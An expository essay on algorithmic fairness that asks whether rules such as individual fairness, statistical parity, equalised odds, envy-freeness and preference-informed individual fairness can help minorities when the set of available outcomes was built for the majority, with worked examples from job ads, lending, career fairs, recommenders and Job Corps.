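# Biased outcome spaces: can fairness algorithms help minorities when the available outcomes were made for the majority?

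## What an outcome space is and how fairness definitions use it

An outcome space is the set of outcomes that a decision-maker can assign to people. A bank's may contain only two, approving a loan application and refusing it. A website's contains the advertisements it can show a visitor, and a judge's, when deciding what happens to a defendant before trial, contains the options that the law and the local courts provide. Algorithmic fairness, the branch of computer science that studies discrimination by automated decision systems, has produced many rules for distributing such outcomes. Most of these rules take the available outcomes as given. But an outcome space may be biased before any outcome is assigned, because it serves some people poorly, for instance when its makers had the majority's needs in mind.

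### People, outcomes and policies

Job advertising on Facebook is a convenient example because regulators have already ruled on it. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, Carlotta Dotto reported for CNN. In October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Defender of Rights, ruled that the system treats users differently because of their gender and so discriminates indirectly. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

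The mechanism behind the dispute is an auction, which *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes. When an ad space opens on a user's screen, Meta's system compares the total scores of all the ads targeted at that user. An ad's total score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, plus a score for the ad's quality.

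Suppose the platform has only two users, Maya and Tom, and three job ads: one for a software developer, one for a warehouse worker and one for a nursing assistant. In the notation of *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), X is the set of people, here Maya and Tom, and C is the set of outcomes, here the three ads. Δ(C) is the set of all lotteries over C, meaning all the ways to divide a probability of 1 among the ads. A policy π : X → Δ(C) assigns each person i a lottery π(i). If π(Maya) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), Maya sees the developer ad with probability 0.5, the warehouse ad with probability 0.3 and the nursing ad with probability 0.2.

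With a fixed cut-off, two loan applicants whose credit scores differ by one point can get opposite decisions. A lottery addresses this by letting the chance of approval rise gradually with the score.

People also have preferences over lotteries, and p ⪰ᵢ q means that person i likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q. It is often easier to give each person a utility function uᵢ, which assigns a number to each outcome. The utility of a lottery is then the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

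### Four definitions of fairness

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it its mathematical form. Somebody first has to supply a metric d, a function that states how different any two people are for the purpose in question. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and concede that in practice it will be society's best current approximation to the truth. A policy is individually fair if, for every pair of people i and j,

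D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j).

Here D measures the distance between two lotteries. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. Suppose Maya and Tom have nearly the same qualifications, so d(Maya, Tom) = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Maya's lottery is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Tom's is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The distance is ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, which is the most the rule allows. If the platform moved Tom to (0.8, 0.2, 0), the distance would be ½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3, and the policy would break the rule.

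Usually many policies pass this test, and the decision-maker may pick the one that suits it best. Dwork and colleagues represent its interests with a loss function, which measures how bad it is for the decision-maker to give a certain person a certain outcome. They then look for the policy with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the inequality. With total variation distance, this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

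Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, compares group averages. It holds when the average lottery for women and the average lottery for men are the same, or differ by no more than a small tolerance ε. For example, if the average lottery over the developer, warehouse and nursing ads is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for 1,000 women and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for 1,000 men, about 300 women and 500 men see the developer ad. The total variation distance between the averages is 0.3, so parity fails by a wide margin.

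Meta already uses a rule close to this one. It built the Variance Reduction System for housing ads to settle a case brought by the US Department of Justice in 2022, and later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the aim as statistical parity between the audience an advertiser targets and the audience that sees the ad. In a worked example from Imana and colleagues, men and women are equally eligible to see an ad, but 40% of its deliveries go to men and 60% to women, so the "variance" is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This measure is the total variation distance. The system then adjusts the bids to shift deliveries towards men. The settlement requires the variance by gender to stay below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads shown at least 1,000 times.

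Dwork and colleagues showed with several examples that parity alone is a weak guarantee. The platform could show the developer ad to 300 men who can program and 300 women who cannot, and the percentages would still match.

A different group rule, equalised odds, was an attempt to repair this by taking account of who qualifies. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro require that the decision be independent of group membership once we know the true result that the decision-maker is trying to predict. For a bank the true result is whether the applicant would repay:

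P(approve | group 1, would repay) = P(approve | group 2, would repay),

and the same equation must hold for those who would not repay. Imagine 100 applicants from each group. In group 1, 80 would repay and 20 would not; in group 2, 40 would repay and 60 would not. If the bank approves 75% of the repayers and 10% of the others in both groups, it lends to 60 + 2 = 62 people in group 1 and to 30 + 6 = 36 in group 2. Equalised odds holds although statistical parity does not. Hardt and colleagues count it as an advantage that their rule always permits a perfectly accurate decision. A bank that could foresee repayment exactly would lend to 80 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2, and parity would forbid it. They also offer a milder version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the equation for the repayers.

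Unlike these rules, envy-freeness takes people's preferences into account. The idea comes from the economics of fair division, where the classic problem is how to cut a cake. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) traces envy-freeness to work by Foley in 1967 and Varian in 1974, then applies it to automated decisions. A policy is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's lottery to their own: π(i) ⪰ᵢ π(j) for all i and j.

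Suppose Maya values the developer ad at 1, the warehouse ad at 0.2 and the nursing ad at 0.6, while Tom values them at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. With the lotteries that passed the individual fairness test, Maya's is worth 0.5 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.68 to her and Tom's would be worth 0.6 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.72, so she envies him slightly. Tom gets 0.58 from his own lottery and would get 0.54 from hers, so he doesn't envy her. If the platform instead always shows Maya the developer ad and Tom the warehouse ad, each gets their favourite and neither envies the other, but the distance between the lotteries is 1, ten times what individual fairness allows. Kim and colleagues devised preference-informed individual fairness to permit such departures from individual fairness when the people affected prefer them.

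The platform could always avoid envy by giving everyone their favourite ad, since showing an ad to one person does not use it up for another. It does not do this because it chooses ads to minimise its loss function, and the ad a user likes best may not be the one that earns the most.

### Where the list comes from

All four definitions use the set C, but none places any condition on it. Individual fairness and statistical parity measure distances between lotteries over C, equalised odds compares the rates of the possible answers in C, and envy-freeness uses people's preferences about the items in C. If the warehouse firm halved the wage in its ad, the distance between Maya's and Tom's lotteries would still be 0.1, because the calculation uses only the probabilities. Envy-freeness does depend on what people think of the ads, but only through comparisons between one person's lottery and another's.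 If Maya's utility for every ad were halved, she would envy Tom in exactly the same cases as before. A policy that gives everybody the same lottery satisfies all four definitions, whatever C contains.

The computation relies on the same assumption. The size of the linear program in Dwork and colleagues' paper depends on the number of people and the number of outcomes, so someone must list both the people and the outcomes before a computer can solve it.

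In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) came closer than most to treating the set of outcomes as an object of its own. They split a decision into three spaces. The construct space holds the qualities that ought to matter, such as an applicant's intelligence; the observed space holds what a college can measure, such as an IQ score; and the decision space holds the outcomes and a measure of the distance between any two of them. For college admissions, the decision space might be a plain yes or no, or it might be a prediction of each applicant's performance, to which the college later applies a threshold. A person has to choose between them. But Friedler and colleagues go on to examine the inputs. They ask what one must assume about the link between true qualities and measured ones before calling a decision fair, and they take the set of outcomes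 as given.

Newer work mostly begins in the same way. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) offers a general framework for writing down and comparing fairness measures. It starts with two finite sets, one of agents and one of resources. One of its measures, equity, is a partial exception to the pattern. Equity requires that the total value each person receives be at least as great as that person's need. If all the resources together are worth less to a person than the person needs, equity fails under every possible allocation, so the measure can reveal a shortage. It does not address how those resources came to be the available ones.

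*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) shows that whether a fair policy exists can depend on which actions are available. The paper takes a set of actions numbered 1 to L and derives when some policy can equalise expected results between groups. The condition is a linear equation in the probabilities of the actions. Suppose there are two actions, with expected results of 0.2 and 0.4 for one group and 0.6 and 0.9 for the other. Any mixture of the two gives the first group an expected result between 0.2 and 0.4 and the second group one between 0.6 and 0.9. These ranges do not overlap, so no policy over those two actions can equalise expected results. Adding a third action might make this possible, but the derivation holds the set of actions fixed.

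In practice someone always chooses C, and in lending it is usually the lender. Textbook examples reduce the outcomes to "approve" or "refuse", but approving means approving a particular loan, with an amount, interest rate and repayment period that the bank set beforehand. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) points out that even an approved borrower may end up worse off than without the loan if they cannot repay it. Dwork and colleagues had in mind a case with more than two outcomes. A tracking network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, and Capital One used the segment to decide which credit card, on which terms, to show each visitor. The fairness rule Dwork and colleagues proposed governs how the network assigns people to segments, but the bank still writes the offers.

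Dwork and colleagues describe how a hostile lender could use that freedom. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people from the majority. Everyone with a low score sees a loan ad with poor terms, and everyone else sees one with good terms. Individual fairness permits this because the metric puts the two credit groups far apart. The lender then replaces the ad with poor terms with an insulting message meant to drive customers away, and loses 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. Individual fairness still holds, since the lender has changed only one item in C and people with similar scores still see the same thing. Dwork and colleagues respond by insisting on statistical parity in such cases, which would expose both groups to the message at equal rates, so the lender would lose the same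 share of the majority as of the minority. This protects the minority by deterring the lender, but the insult remains available as an outcome.

Several parties determine the outcome space for job ads. Employers decide which jobs exist, what they pay and how the ads describe them. They also set the targeting, and Maya's outcome space contains only the ads whose targeting includes her. Meta adds its own conditions. For example, it refuses to run a housing, job or credit ad that the advertiser has not labelled as one. The Variance Reduction System acts after these decisions. It can change the odds that Maya sees the warehouse ad, but it cannot show her an ad for a part-time developer job if no employer has placed one.

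Fairness rules distribute the outcomes in C. If the people who assembled C had a majority in mind, or included outcomes that harm a minority, can any distribution rule make up for that? If not, who should judge or change C, and by what standard?

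## Preference-informed fairness and the assumption its authors named

If the available outcomes suit some people badly, a rule that considers what people want seems most likely to help them. Kim and colleagues designed such a rule, preference-informed individual fairness (PIIF), because they saw that individual fairness can hurt the people it should protect. If majority and minority applicants have the same qualifications, a decision-maker can comply with individual fairness by giving everybody the outcome that the majority prefers. PIIF allows the decision-maker to give minority applicants an outcome they prefer instead. But as Kim and colleagues noted, PIIF assumes that somebody else has already settled the list of outcomes, and this limits what it can do.

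### Four students at a career fair

In the paper's main example, a university arranges interviews at a career fair for software developers. Each student can have at most one interview, and the university judges qualifications by grades in computer science. Three equally qualified students, here called Ana, Ben and Chloe, rank the three employers, X, Y and Z, differently, perhaps because of where the jobs are or how much free time they leave.

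| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Chloe | Z | X | Y |

Sending each student to their first choice would violate individual fairness. The students' grades match, so the distance d between any two of them is about 0, and their lotteries must be nearly identical. But if Ana is certain to meet X and Ben is certain to meet Y, the distance between their lotteries is 1. The university could satisfy individual fairness by sending all three students to X, which is Ben's last choice, or by giving each student a one-in-three chance of meeting each employer. Either way, at least one student loses an interview that no other student wanted as much.

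Envy-freeness allows the first-choice solution. Balcan and colleagues had proposed envy-freeness a year earlier as an alternative to individual fairness, mainly because it needs no similarity metric, and they doubted anyone could produce a credible one. In their example, a bank offers Bob a credit card with worse fees than Alice's. This is fair if Bob still prefers his own card, for instance because its rewards suit him better.

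A fourth student, Dev, ranks the employers as Ana does but has much lower grades. If Ana meets X and Dev gets no interview, Dev envies Ana, so envy-freeness forbids this outcome however few interviews X can offer. Kim and colleagues consider the outcome reasonable, because the metric puts Dev far from Ana and the university has therefore disappointed him without discriminating against him. Kim and colleagues wanted a rule that keeps disappointment separate from discrimination and still lets Ana, Ben and Chloe have their first choices.

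### How PIIF works

PIIF compares people in pairs. To check whether Ana has a complaint when she compares herself with Ben, one proceeds as follows:

1. Take the lottery that Ben actually gets.
2. Find all the lotteries within distance d(Ana, Ben) of it. These are the ones that individual fairness would have allowed Ana to have, given Ben's.
3. Look for one among them that Ana likes no better than her actual lottery. If there is one, she has no complaint.

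The same check then applies to Ben compared with Ana, and to every other pair in both directions. In symbols, a policy π satisfies PIIF if for every i and j there is an alternative lottery p(i, j) such that

D(p(i, j), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j) and π(i) ⪰ᵢ p(i, j).

Nobody receives the alternative lottery, which serves only as a standard of comparison.

Suppose that at the career fair Ana, Ben and Chloe get their first choices and Dev gets nothing. When Ana compares herself with Ben, the alternative can be Ben's interview with Y, which is at distance 0 from what Ben gets, and Ana prefers her interview with X. The same reasoning covers the other comparisons among the three. If the metric puts Dev at distance 1 from the others, every possible lottery is close enough to what the others get, so his alternative can be what he already has. The policy therefore satisfies PIIF, although it violates both individual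 fairness and envy-freeness.

PIIF still offers protection in the previous section's example of Maya and Tom, the two job-ad users. Maya values the developer ad at 1, the nursing ad at 0.6 and the warehouse ad at 0.2, and the distance between her and Tom is 0.1. Suppose the platform always shows Tom the developer ad and Maya the nursing ad. The worst lottery for Maya within 0.1 of Tom's gives her the developer ad with probability 0.9 and the warehouse ad with probability 0.1, which is worth 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 to her. She gets only 0.6, so the policy violates PIIF. If their qualifications differed enough to make the distance 0.8, the worst permitted lottery would be worth only 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 to her, and the nursing ad would satisfy PIIF's requirement for Maya.

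Every policy that is individually fair or envy-free satisfies PIIF. If the policy is individually fair, the alternative in each comparison can be the person's own lottery. Individual fairness guarantees that it is close enough to the other person's, and the person can't prefer it to their own because the two are the same. If the policy is envy-free, the alternative can be the other person's lottery, which is at distance 0 from itself and which the person doesn't prefer to their own. A PIIF policy always exists, because the decision-maker can give everyone the same lottery, which is individually fair.

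Kim and colleagues also considered metric envy-freeness, a simpler mixture of the two older rules that lets a person envy another by no more than the distance between them. They found it too permissive. For example, suppose there are two outcomes, and two people at distance 0.5 have different favourites. Each values their favourite at 1 and the other outcome at 0.5. If each gets the other's favourite, their envy is exactly 0.5, so the policy satisfies metric envy-freeness but violates PIIF, and a swap would please both.

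The extra comparisons make the computation larger but still manageable. If people judge lotteries by their average utility and D is the total variation distance, all the PIIF conditions become linear inequalities. With 100 people and four outcomes, the computer has to calculate 400 probabilities for the policy and another 39,600 for the alternatives, four for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of people.

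### How much people can gain, and how much they can still lose

Kim and colleagues measure how much individual fairness can reduce social welfare, which they define as the sum of everyone's utility. Suppose there are 100 equally qualified people and four outcomes, with 25 people favouring each. Everyone values their favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. PIIF allows the decision-maker to give everyone their favourite, for a total welfare of 100. Individual fairness requires the same lottery for everyone. Since only 25 people favour each outcome, the expected total is 25 whatever the lottery's probabilities. In general, the ratio between the two totals in this construction equals the number of outcomes.

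If 70 people instead favour the first outcome and 10 favour each of the others, the individually fair policy with the highest welfare gives everyone the first outcome. Total welfare is then 70, and 30 people get nothing they value. A decision-maker who cares only about welfare would choose this policy, so the minority can be neglected without any ill will.

One could object that these examples treat everybody as identical, which makes individual fairness unusually strict. The authors themselves call this unsatisfying, and they prove a similar result for advertising in which each ad has its own metric. Two people count as similar for an ad exactly to the extent that they value it equally. Suppose all 100 users value a general ad at 1, while 10 of them value a specialised ad at 10 and the other 90 value it at 0. If the 10 see the specialised ad and the rest see the general one, total welfare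 is 100 + 90 = 190. Because everyone values the general ad equally, individual fairness requires that everyone see it with the same probability. Raising the chance that the 10 see the specialised ad then lowers the chance that the other 90 see the general one, so total welfare cannot exceed 100, whereas PIIF permits the policy that achieves 190.

However, PIIF permits such improvements but does not require them, and it also permits policies that leave people worse off than individual fairness would. Proposition 3.4 of the paper shows this with two equally large groups, S and T, whose members are all equally qualified, and three outcomes, p, q and r. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the decision-maker and to the person who gets it, where ε is a small positive number.

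| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the decision-maker if a member of S gets it | ½ + ε | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the decision-maker if a member of T gets it | ½ + ε | 0 | 1 |
| Value to a member of S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value to a member of T | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under individual fairness, everyone must get the same lottery. Outcomes q and r each earn the decision-maker an average of ½ per person, so it chooses p, and everyone gets the outcome they want. Under PIIF, the decision-maker can give q to S and r to T, which earns it 1 per person. Both outcomes are worthless to everyone, so nobody envies anyone else, and an envy-free policy satisfies PIIF. With 100 people, welfare falls from 100 to 0.

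Kim and colleagues accept this result. They wanted to separate preventing discrimination from promoting welfare, and they note that a decision-maker can add a condition to promote welfare. The condition could require total welfare to be at least as high as under some individually fair policy, or even require that no one do worse than under that policy. In the example, either condition would restore p, but neither could if p were missing from the list.

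### A version for groups

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) had already brought preferences into the debate about group fairness in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. They argued that requiring equality between groups can be needlessly strict when a different policy would give every group favourable decisions more often. They proposed two conditions. "Preferred treatment" holds if each group gets at least as many favourable decisions from its own decision rule as it would from another group's. "Preferred impact" holds if each group gets at least as many as it would under a policy that gives all groups favourable decisions at the same rate.

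They tested both conditions on artificial data for 20,000 people. Without any fairness condition, an algorithm was 87% accurate and gave favourable decisions to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. Requiring equal rates reduced accuracy to 57%. An algorithm that satisfied preferred impact was 76% accurate and gave both groups more favourable decisions than equal rates did. On real data, each condition alone reduced accuracy less than parity did, but on a dataset about incomes the two together reduced it slightly more.

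This approach suits decisions such as bail, where everybody wants the same outcome. It measures a group's preference by counting favourable decisions, so it cannot represent a minority that wants a different outcome. Some members may also be worse off even when their group gains overall. Zafar and colleagues left individual preferences to future work.

Kim and colleagues sketch preference-informed statistical parity at the end of their paper. A policy meets this criterion if there is an alternative policy that changes nothing for people outside the protected group, satisfies statistical parity, and gives no member of the protected group something they would prefer to what they actually get.

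For example, a platform shows each user either a full-time or a part-time job. In the protected group of 100 people, 80 want the full-time job and 20 want the part-time one. All 100 people outside the group want the full-time job. If everyone sees the job they want, 80% of the protected group and 100% of the others see the full-time job, so statistical parity fails. The preference-informed version holds because no member of the protected group would gain from the alternative policy, which shows everyone the full-time job. If the platform instead showed the part-time job to the whole protected group, 80 of its members would prefer the alternative, and the policy would fail. The rule thus allows unequal rates only where they match what people want, which is possible here only because someone is offering a part-time job.

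### The three assumptions

Kim and colleagues close by stating the assumptions behind their work, beginning with the outcome space, which they take as given. They write that this could be a problem if the outcomes are biased toward the majority's preferences or, worse, harm the minority. Individual fairness and envy-freeness have the same problem, and PIIF "does not escape entirely". But they think PIIF may ease it, because it allows members of the minority to receive outcomes they prefer. They call the fairness of the outcomes themselves "an exciting direction for further inquiry".

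They also assume that a departure from individual fairness is fair whenever it agrees with the preferences of the people affected. This follows from their view that fairness rules exist to protect individuals' welfare. They concede that fairness sometimes has a different meaning in law, and cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Where fairness means treating people as equals, society may have to go against individuals' preferences, and PIIF does not cover such cases.

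Finally, they assume that the decision-maker knows everyone's preferences. Methods exist for inferring preferences from behaviour, and advertising platforms have a commercial interest in doing so. But the authors warn that these methods may be less accurate for a minority, which would add another bias.

Even good data on some people's preferences may not be enough to prevent envy in the wider population. Balcan and colleagues studied a decision-maker who knows the preferences of a sample, finds an envy-free policy for it and then extends the policy to everyone else. If q numbers describe each person, a sample of 4^q/2 people is in some cases almost certain to be too small to prevent substantial envy. For ten numbers, that is 524,288 people. A much smaller sample suffices if the policy is a mixture of sufficiently simple rules. When Kim and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether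 similar guarantees hold for PIIF.

The assumption about preferences also makes the one about outcomes harder to notice. Balcan and colleagues suggest using how often people click on an ad to measure how much they value it. An ad that no employer has placed gets no clicks, so click data contain no direct evidence that anyone wants it.

### When the preferred outcome exists and when it does not

How much PIIF can ease the problem depends on why the minority is doing badly. Suppose ten equally qualified students come to the career fair. Eight assign a value of 1 to an interview with X, 0.5 to one with Y and 0 to one with Z. The other two assign 0.1 to X, 0.2 to Y and 1 to Z.

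If Z is at the fair, the university may still send all ten students to X. The two then get 0.1 each, and the fault lies in the assignment. Individual fairness would prevent the university from sending just those two to Z, whereas PIIF permits it. They would then get 1 each, and the other eight would lose nothing. But PIIF does not require the change, because sending everyone to X is individually fair and therefore also satisfies PIIF. If X sponsors the fair, the university may prefer to keep sending everyone to X.

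If Z never came, the best the university could do for the two students would be to send them to Y. PIIF permits this too, and it doubles what they get, from 0.1 to 0.2. So the authors' claim that PIIF may ease the problem is partly true even here. But the students still get far less than the 1 that Z would have given them, and no PIIF policy can give them an interview with Z. The extra welfare condition does not help either, because it compares the policy with another policy that uses the same employers.

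The university would not find a problem by checking its policy, either. With eight students at X and two at Y, everyone has their favourite among the employers present, so the policy is envy-free and satisfies PIIF. The notation cannot express the students' wish to meet Z, because ⪰ᵢ compares only lotteries over the outcomes in C.

### Research since PIIF

Kim and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their paper in 2020. No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to build directly on PIIF, and the most closely related ones still start from a given set of outcomes.

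In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) call an algorithm envy-free if, before it classifies people, none of them would rather belong to another group. They prove that for yes-or-no decisions, an envy-free algorithm must satisfy error rate balance (also called equalised odds), provided that people's preferences do not depend on their group. That condition fails when a minority wants something different from the majority. A statistical rule may then be a poor guide to whether members of the minority are content with how the algorithm treats them.

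In refugee resettlement, a planner may care more about giving similar families equally good prospects than about sending them to the same town. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for families who arrive in batches. The expected value of their placements, such as the chance of finding work, may differ only in proportion to how different the families are. Two similar families can therefore go to different towns, which ordinary individual fairness would forbid. Like PIIF, the rule allows this, but it uses the values in the planner's objective instead of the families' own rankings, and the towns come from a fixed list.

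Research on recommender systems has moved in a similar direction. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) point out that existing measures either compare how well the system serves different users, regardless of whether those users are similar, or compare the items that similar users see, regardless of whether the items are relevant to them. Their new measure combines user similarity with recommendation quality, but it does not address which items the catalogue should contain. Preferences have not become a standard part of fairness research either. In a survey by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, the definitions of individual and group fairness compare predictions and leave out what people want.

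Valera, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on group preferences, has since helped to develop a method for estimating how much people benefit. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) calculate the utility that a lending policy gives to the bank and to each group of applicants, then show the bank and a regulator which combinations are possible. On German credit data, with a separate cut-off for each group, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum utility when the aim was to help the worst-off group, but less than 75% when the aim was to remove all differences between groups. This calculation could reveal that one group gains little even from an approved loan, which PIIF would not detect. But the method only compares policies for deciding whom to approve, and none of them changes the terms of the loan.

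## Two defects: outcomes made for the majority and outcomes that harm the minority

Kim and colleagues warned that the available outcomes might be tailored to the majority or harmful to the minority, but defined neither defect. The distinction matters because somebody has to add an outcome to a list that suits only the majority, but improve or remove an outcome that harms the minority.

### Defining the defects

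Let vᵢ(c) be the benefit that person i gets from outcome c, by some stated measure such as earnings or health. The most that person i can get from the list is their ceiling:

ceiling(i) = the largest vᵢ(c) among all c in C.

An outcome space is majority-tailored if a typical majority member's ceiling is much higher than a typical minority member's. "Typical" can mean the group's median, and whoever applies the test has to specify how large a gap counts as "much higher".

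In the earlier career fair example, eight students value employer X at 1 and two students want to meet employer Z. If only X and Y attend, the ceiling is 1 for each of the eight and 0.2 for each of the two, who slightly prefer Y to X. If Z also attends, the ceiling is 1 for all ten students, so the gap disappears.

An outcome harms a person if it leaves them worse off than receiving nothing. Because results are often uncertain, the comparison has to use averages. Suppose a loan is worth 2 to a borrower who repays it and −5 to one who defaults, and no loan is worth 0. For someone with a 90% chance of repaying, the loan is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 on average. For someone with a 70% chance, it is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1, so the same loan helps one borrower and harms the other. An outcome space has this defect if it contains an outcome that harms a typical minority member.

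Either defect can occur alone. A bank whose only loan charges interest has nothing to offer customers whose religion forbids interest. The best outcome they can get is far worse than other people's, but the loan doesn't harm them because they don't take it. Another bank might offer a good loan that suits everyone equally and a second loan with ruinous fees. Its loans aren't tailored to any group, but the second one is harmful.

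### Choosing a scale and a baseline

We only need to compare two situations of the same person to test for harm, but to test for tailoring we have to compare one person's benefit with another's, which envy-freeness and PIIF avoid. Suppose we multiplied the values of the two students who want Z by ten, so that X, Y and Z were worth 1, 2 and 10 to them. They would still make the same choices, but without Z the most they could get would be 2, and the fair would seem to favour them over the other eight.

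Balcan and colleagues put everyone's utility for ads on a scale from 0 to 1. This helps only if 0 and 1 mean the same thing for different people. If 1 stands for each person's favourite item on the list, everyone's best option scores 1, and the test can never detect that the list was made for the majority. So 1 has to be defined by something outside the list. A measure such as income avoids the problem, but it leaves out other things people care about, such as free time.

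The definition above uses the majority's ceiling as the baseline for the minority's. Another option is to compare each person's ceiling with the benefit they would get from an outcome made for them. The shortfall is called regret, and designers can try to minimise it when they choose the list of outcomes.

The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a clinic's best treatment gives most patients ten more years of life but gives patients with a rare disease only two. The eight-year gap is not a defect in the clinic's list of treatments if nobody could make a treatment that gives the second group more than two years. Now suppose both groups gain five years, but a feasible new drug would give the patients with the rare disease twelve. Comparing the groups reveals no problem, although these patients could gain seven more years.

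The personal baseline is also less sensitive to scale, since Y is worth 20% of Z to the two students whether we write the values as 0.2 and 1 or as 2 and 10. However, somebody has to judge what outcomes could be made and at what cost, and almost any list looks poor next to what an unlimited budget could buy. It makes sense to use the gap between groups to find a possible problem, and the personal shortfall to check whether a new outcome would help.

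### Problems that are not in the list

A minority can do badly even when the list of outcomes is good, for example because the outcomes are allocated in a biased way. According to *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025), the news organisation ProPublica found in 2019 that Meta showed construction job ads to men 87% of the time, although the advertiser had not targeted the ads by gender. The ads were available to women too, but the platform rarely showed them to women.

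Biased training data can cause such an allocation. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) explains how this might happen with colleges. Meta's system considers how similar users have behaved. Because for-profit colleges targeted other Black people in the past, the system may give a Black user a higher relevance score for such a college.

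The system may also predict the wrong thing. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes a job site that is meant to get people hired, but whose models predict views, clicks and applications. If members of one group often click on glamorous jobs that they seldom get, even perfect predictions of clicks will serve them badly.

A different policy, better data or a better target could solve these problems without any new outcome. None of them changes anyone's ceiling.

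When a programme designed for the majority benefits a minority less, treating that difference as a fact about the minority can make matters worse. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, imagine a programme that benefits a linguistic minority less than the majority, perhaps because it is not available in a language they understand. An official who sees this can add the language. An algorithm that awards places by expected benefit would exclude the group, because it can only choose among the policies it is given. Rehill and Biddle point out that a fairness rule could guarantee the group equal eligibility. But eligibility is worth little to people who can't understand the programme.

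### Recommendations with one set of weights

On the platforms that Hsu and colleagues describe, a retrieval stage first reduces millions of items to hundreds or thousands. Models then estimate how likely the user is to take actions such as clicking on each item or applying for it. A final stage multiplies these estimates by fixed weights, adds them up and shows the item with the highest total. Platforms commonly use the same weights for everyone, because varying them by demographic group could itself count as discrimination.

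Suppose majority users give clicks a weight of 0.8 and applications a weight of 0.2, while minority users do the reverse. The site has two jobs to recommend.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of an application | Value to a majority user | Value to a minority user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glamorous job | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Well-matched job | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

If 80% of users belong to the majority, showing everyone the glamorous job gives an average value of 0.68, against 0.42 for the well-matched job. A site that adjusts its weights to maximise the average will gradually favour the majority's taste. But the list itself is not tailored to the majority, since the best available job for each user has a value of 0.76. Hsu and colleagues tried to reduce such gaps by searching for weights that balance average utility against equality between groups. On all four of their datasets,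 with simulated group preferences, this method produced more equal results than maximising average utility alone and required no new items.

If the retrieval stage selects items for clicks and drops the well-matched job, the final stage can offer only the glamorous job. The minority can then get at most 0.34, because the list that reaches the final stage is made for the majority even though the full catalogue is not. Hsu and colleagues prove that better ranking cannot make up for poor retrieval. If the best item retrieved is better for one set of users than for another by an average of ε, a utility gap of at least ε times the smallest preference weight remains, even when every later stage is perfect.

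Their measure of retrieval quality resembles the ceiling, but it gives clicks and applications equal weight. Both jobs in the example score 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the measure would not reflect the damage done by dropping the well-matched one.

### The "same" training for men and women

Job Corps, the largest US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raises a similar question about which list to examine. In an experiment in the mid-1990s, researchers randomly chose which eligible applicants could enter the programme. Several studies of the data found that women gained less than men. This may be because of the courses they took, rather than because the programme as a whole suits men better. Participants plan their courses with counsellors, and men more often trained for well-paid craft jobs while women more often trained for service jobs.

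*Effect or Treatment Heterogeneity?* (Heiler and Knaus, 2021) separates the effect of the courses from other differences between men and women. As a simplified example, suppose a craft course raises anyone's weekly earnings by $30 and a service course by $5. If 70% of men and 20% of women take the craft course and the rest take the service course, men gain $22.50 on average and women $10. If both groups instead had the average mix, 45% craft and 55% service, both would gain $16.25, so the different course mixes explain the whole gap.

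In the real data, with 9,708 people and 11 versions of the treatment, the mix of courses explained 73% of the gender gap in weekly earnings four years later. Women had no statistically significant gain from the courses they took, but would have gained an estimated $16 a week with the same mix as the whole population. People were not assigned to courses at random, so this estimate depends on the researchers having accounted for everything that influenced both course choice and earnings.

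Job Corps looks tailored to men if the outcomes are defined as "access" and "no access". When each course is treated as a separate outcome, the problem seems to be allocation, because the better courses were already available and women took them less often. The description of a programme should therefore be detailed enough to show what each person receives.

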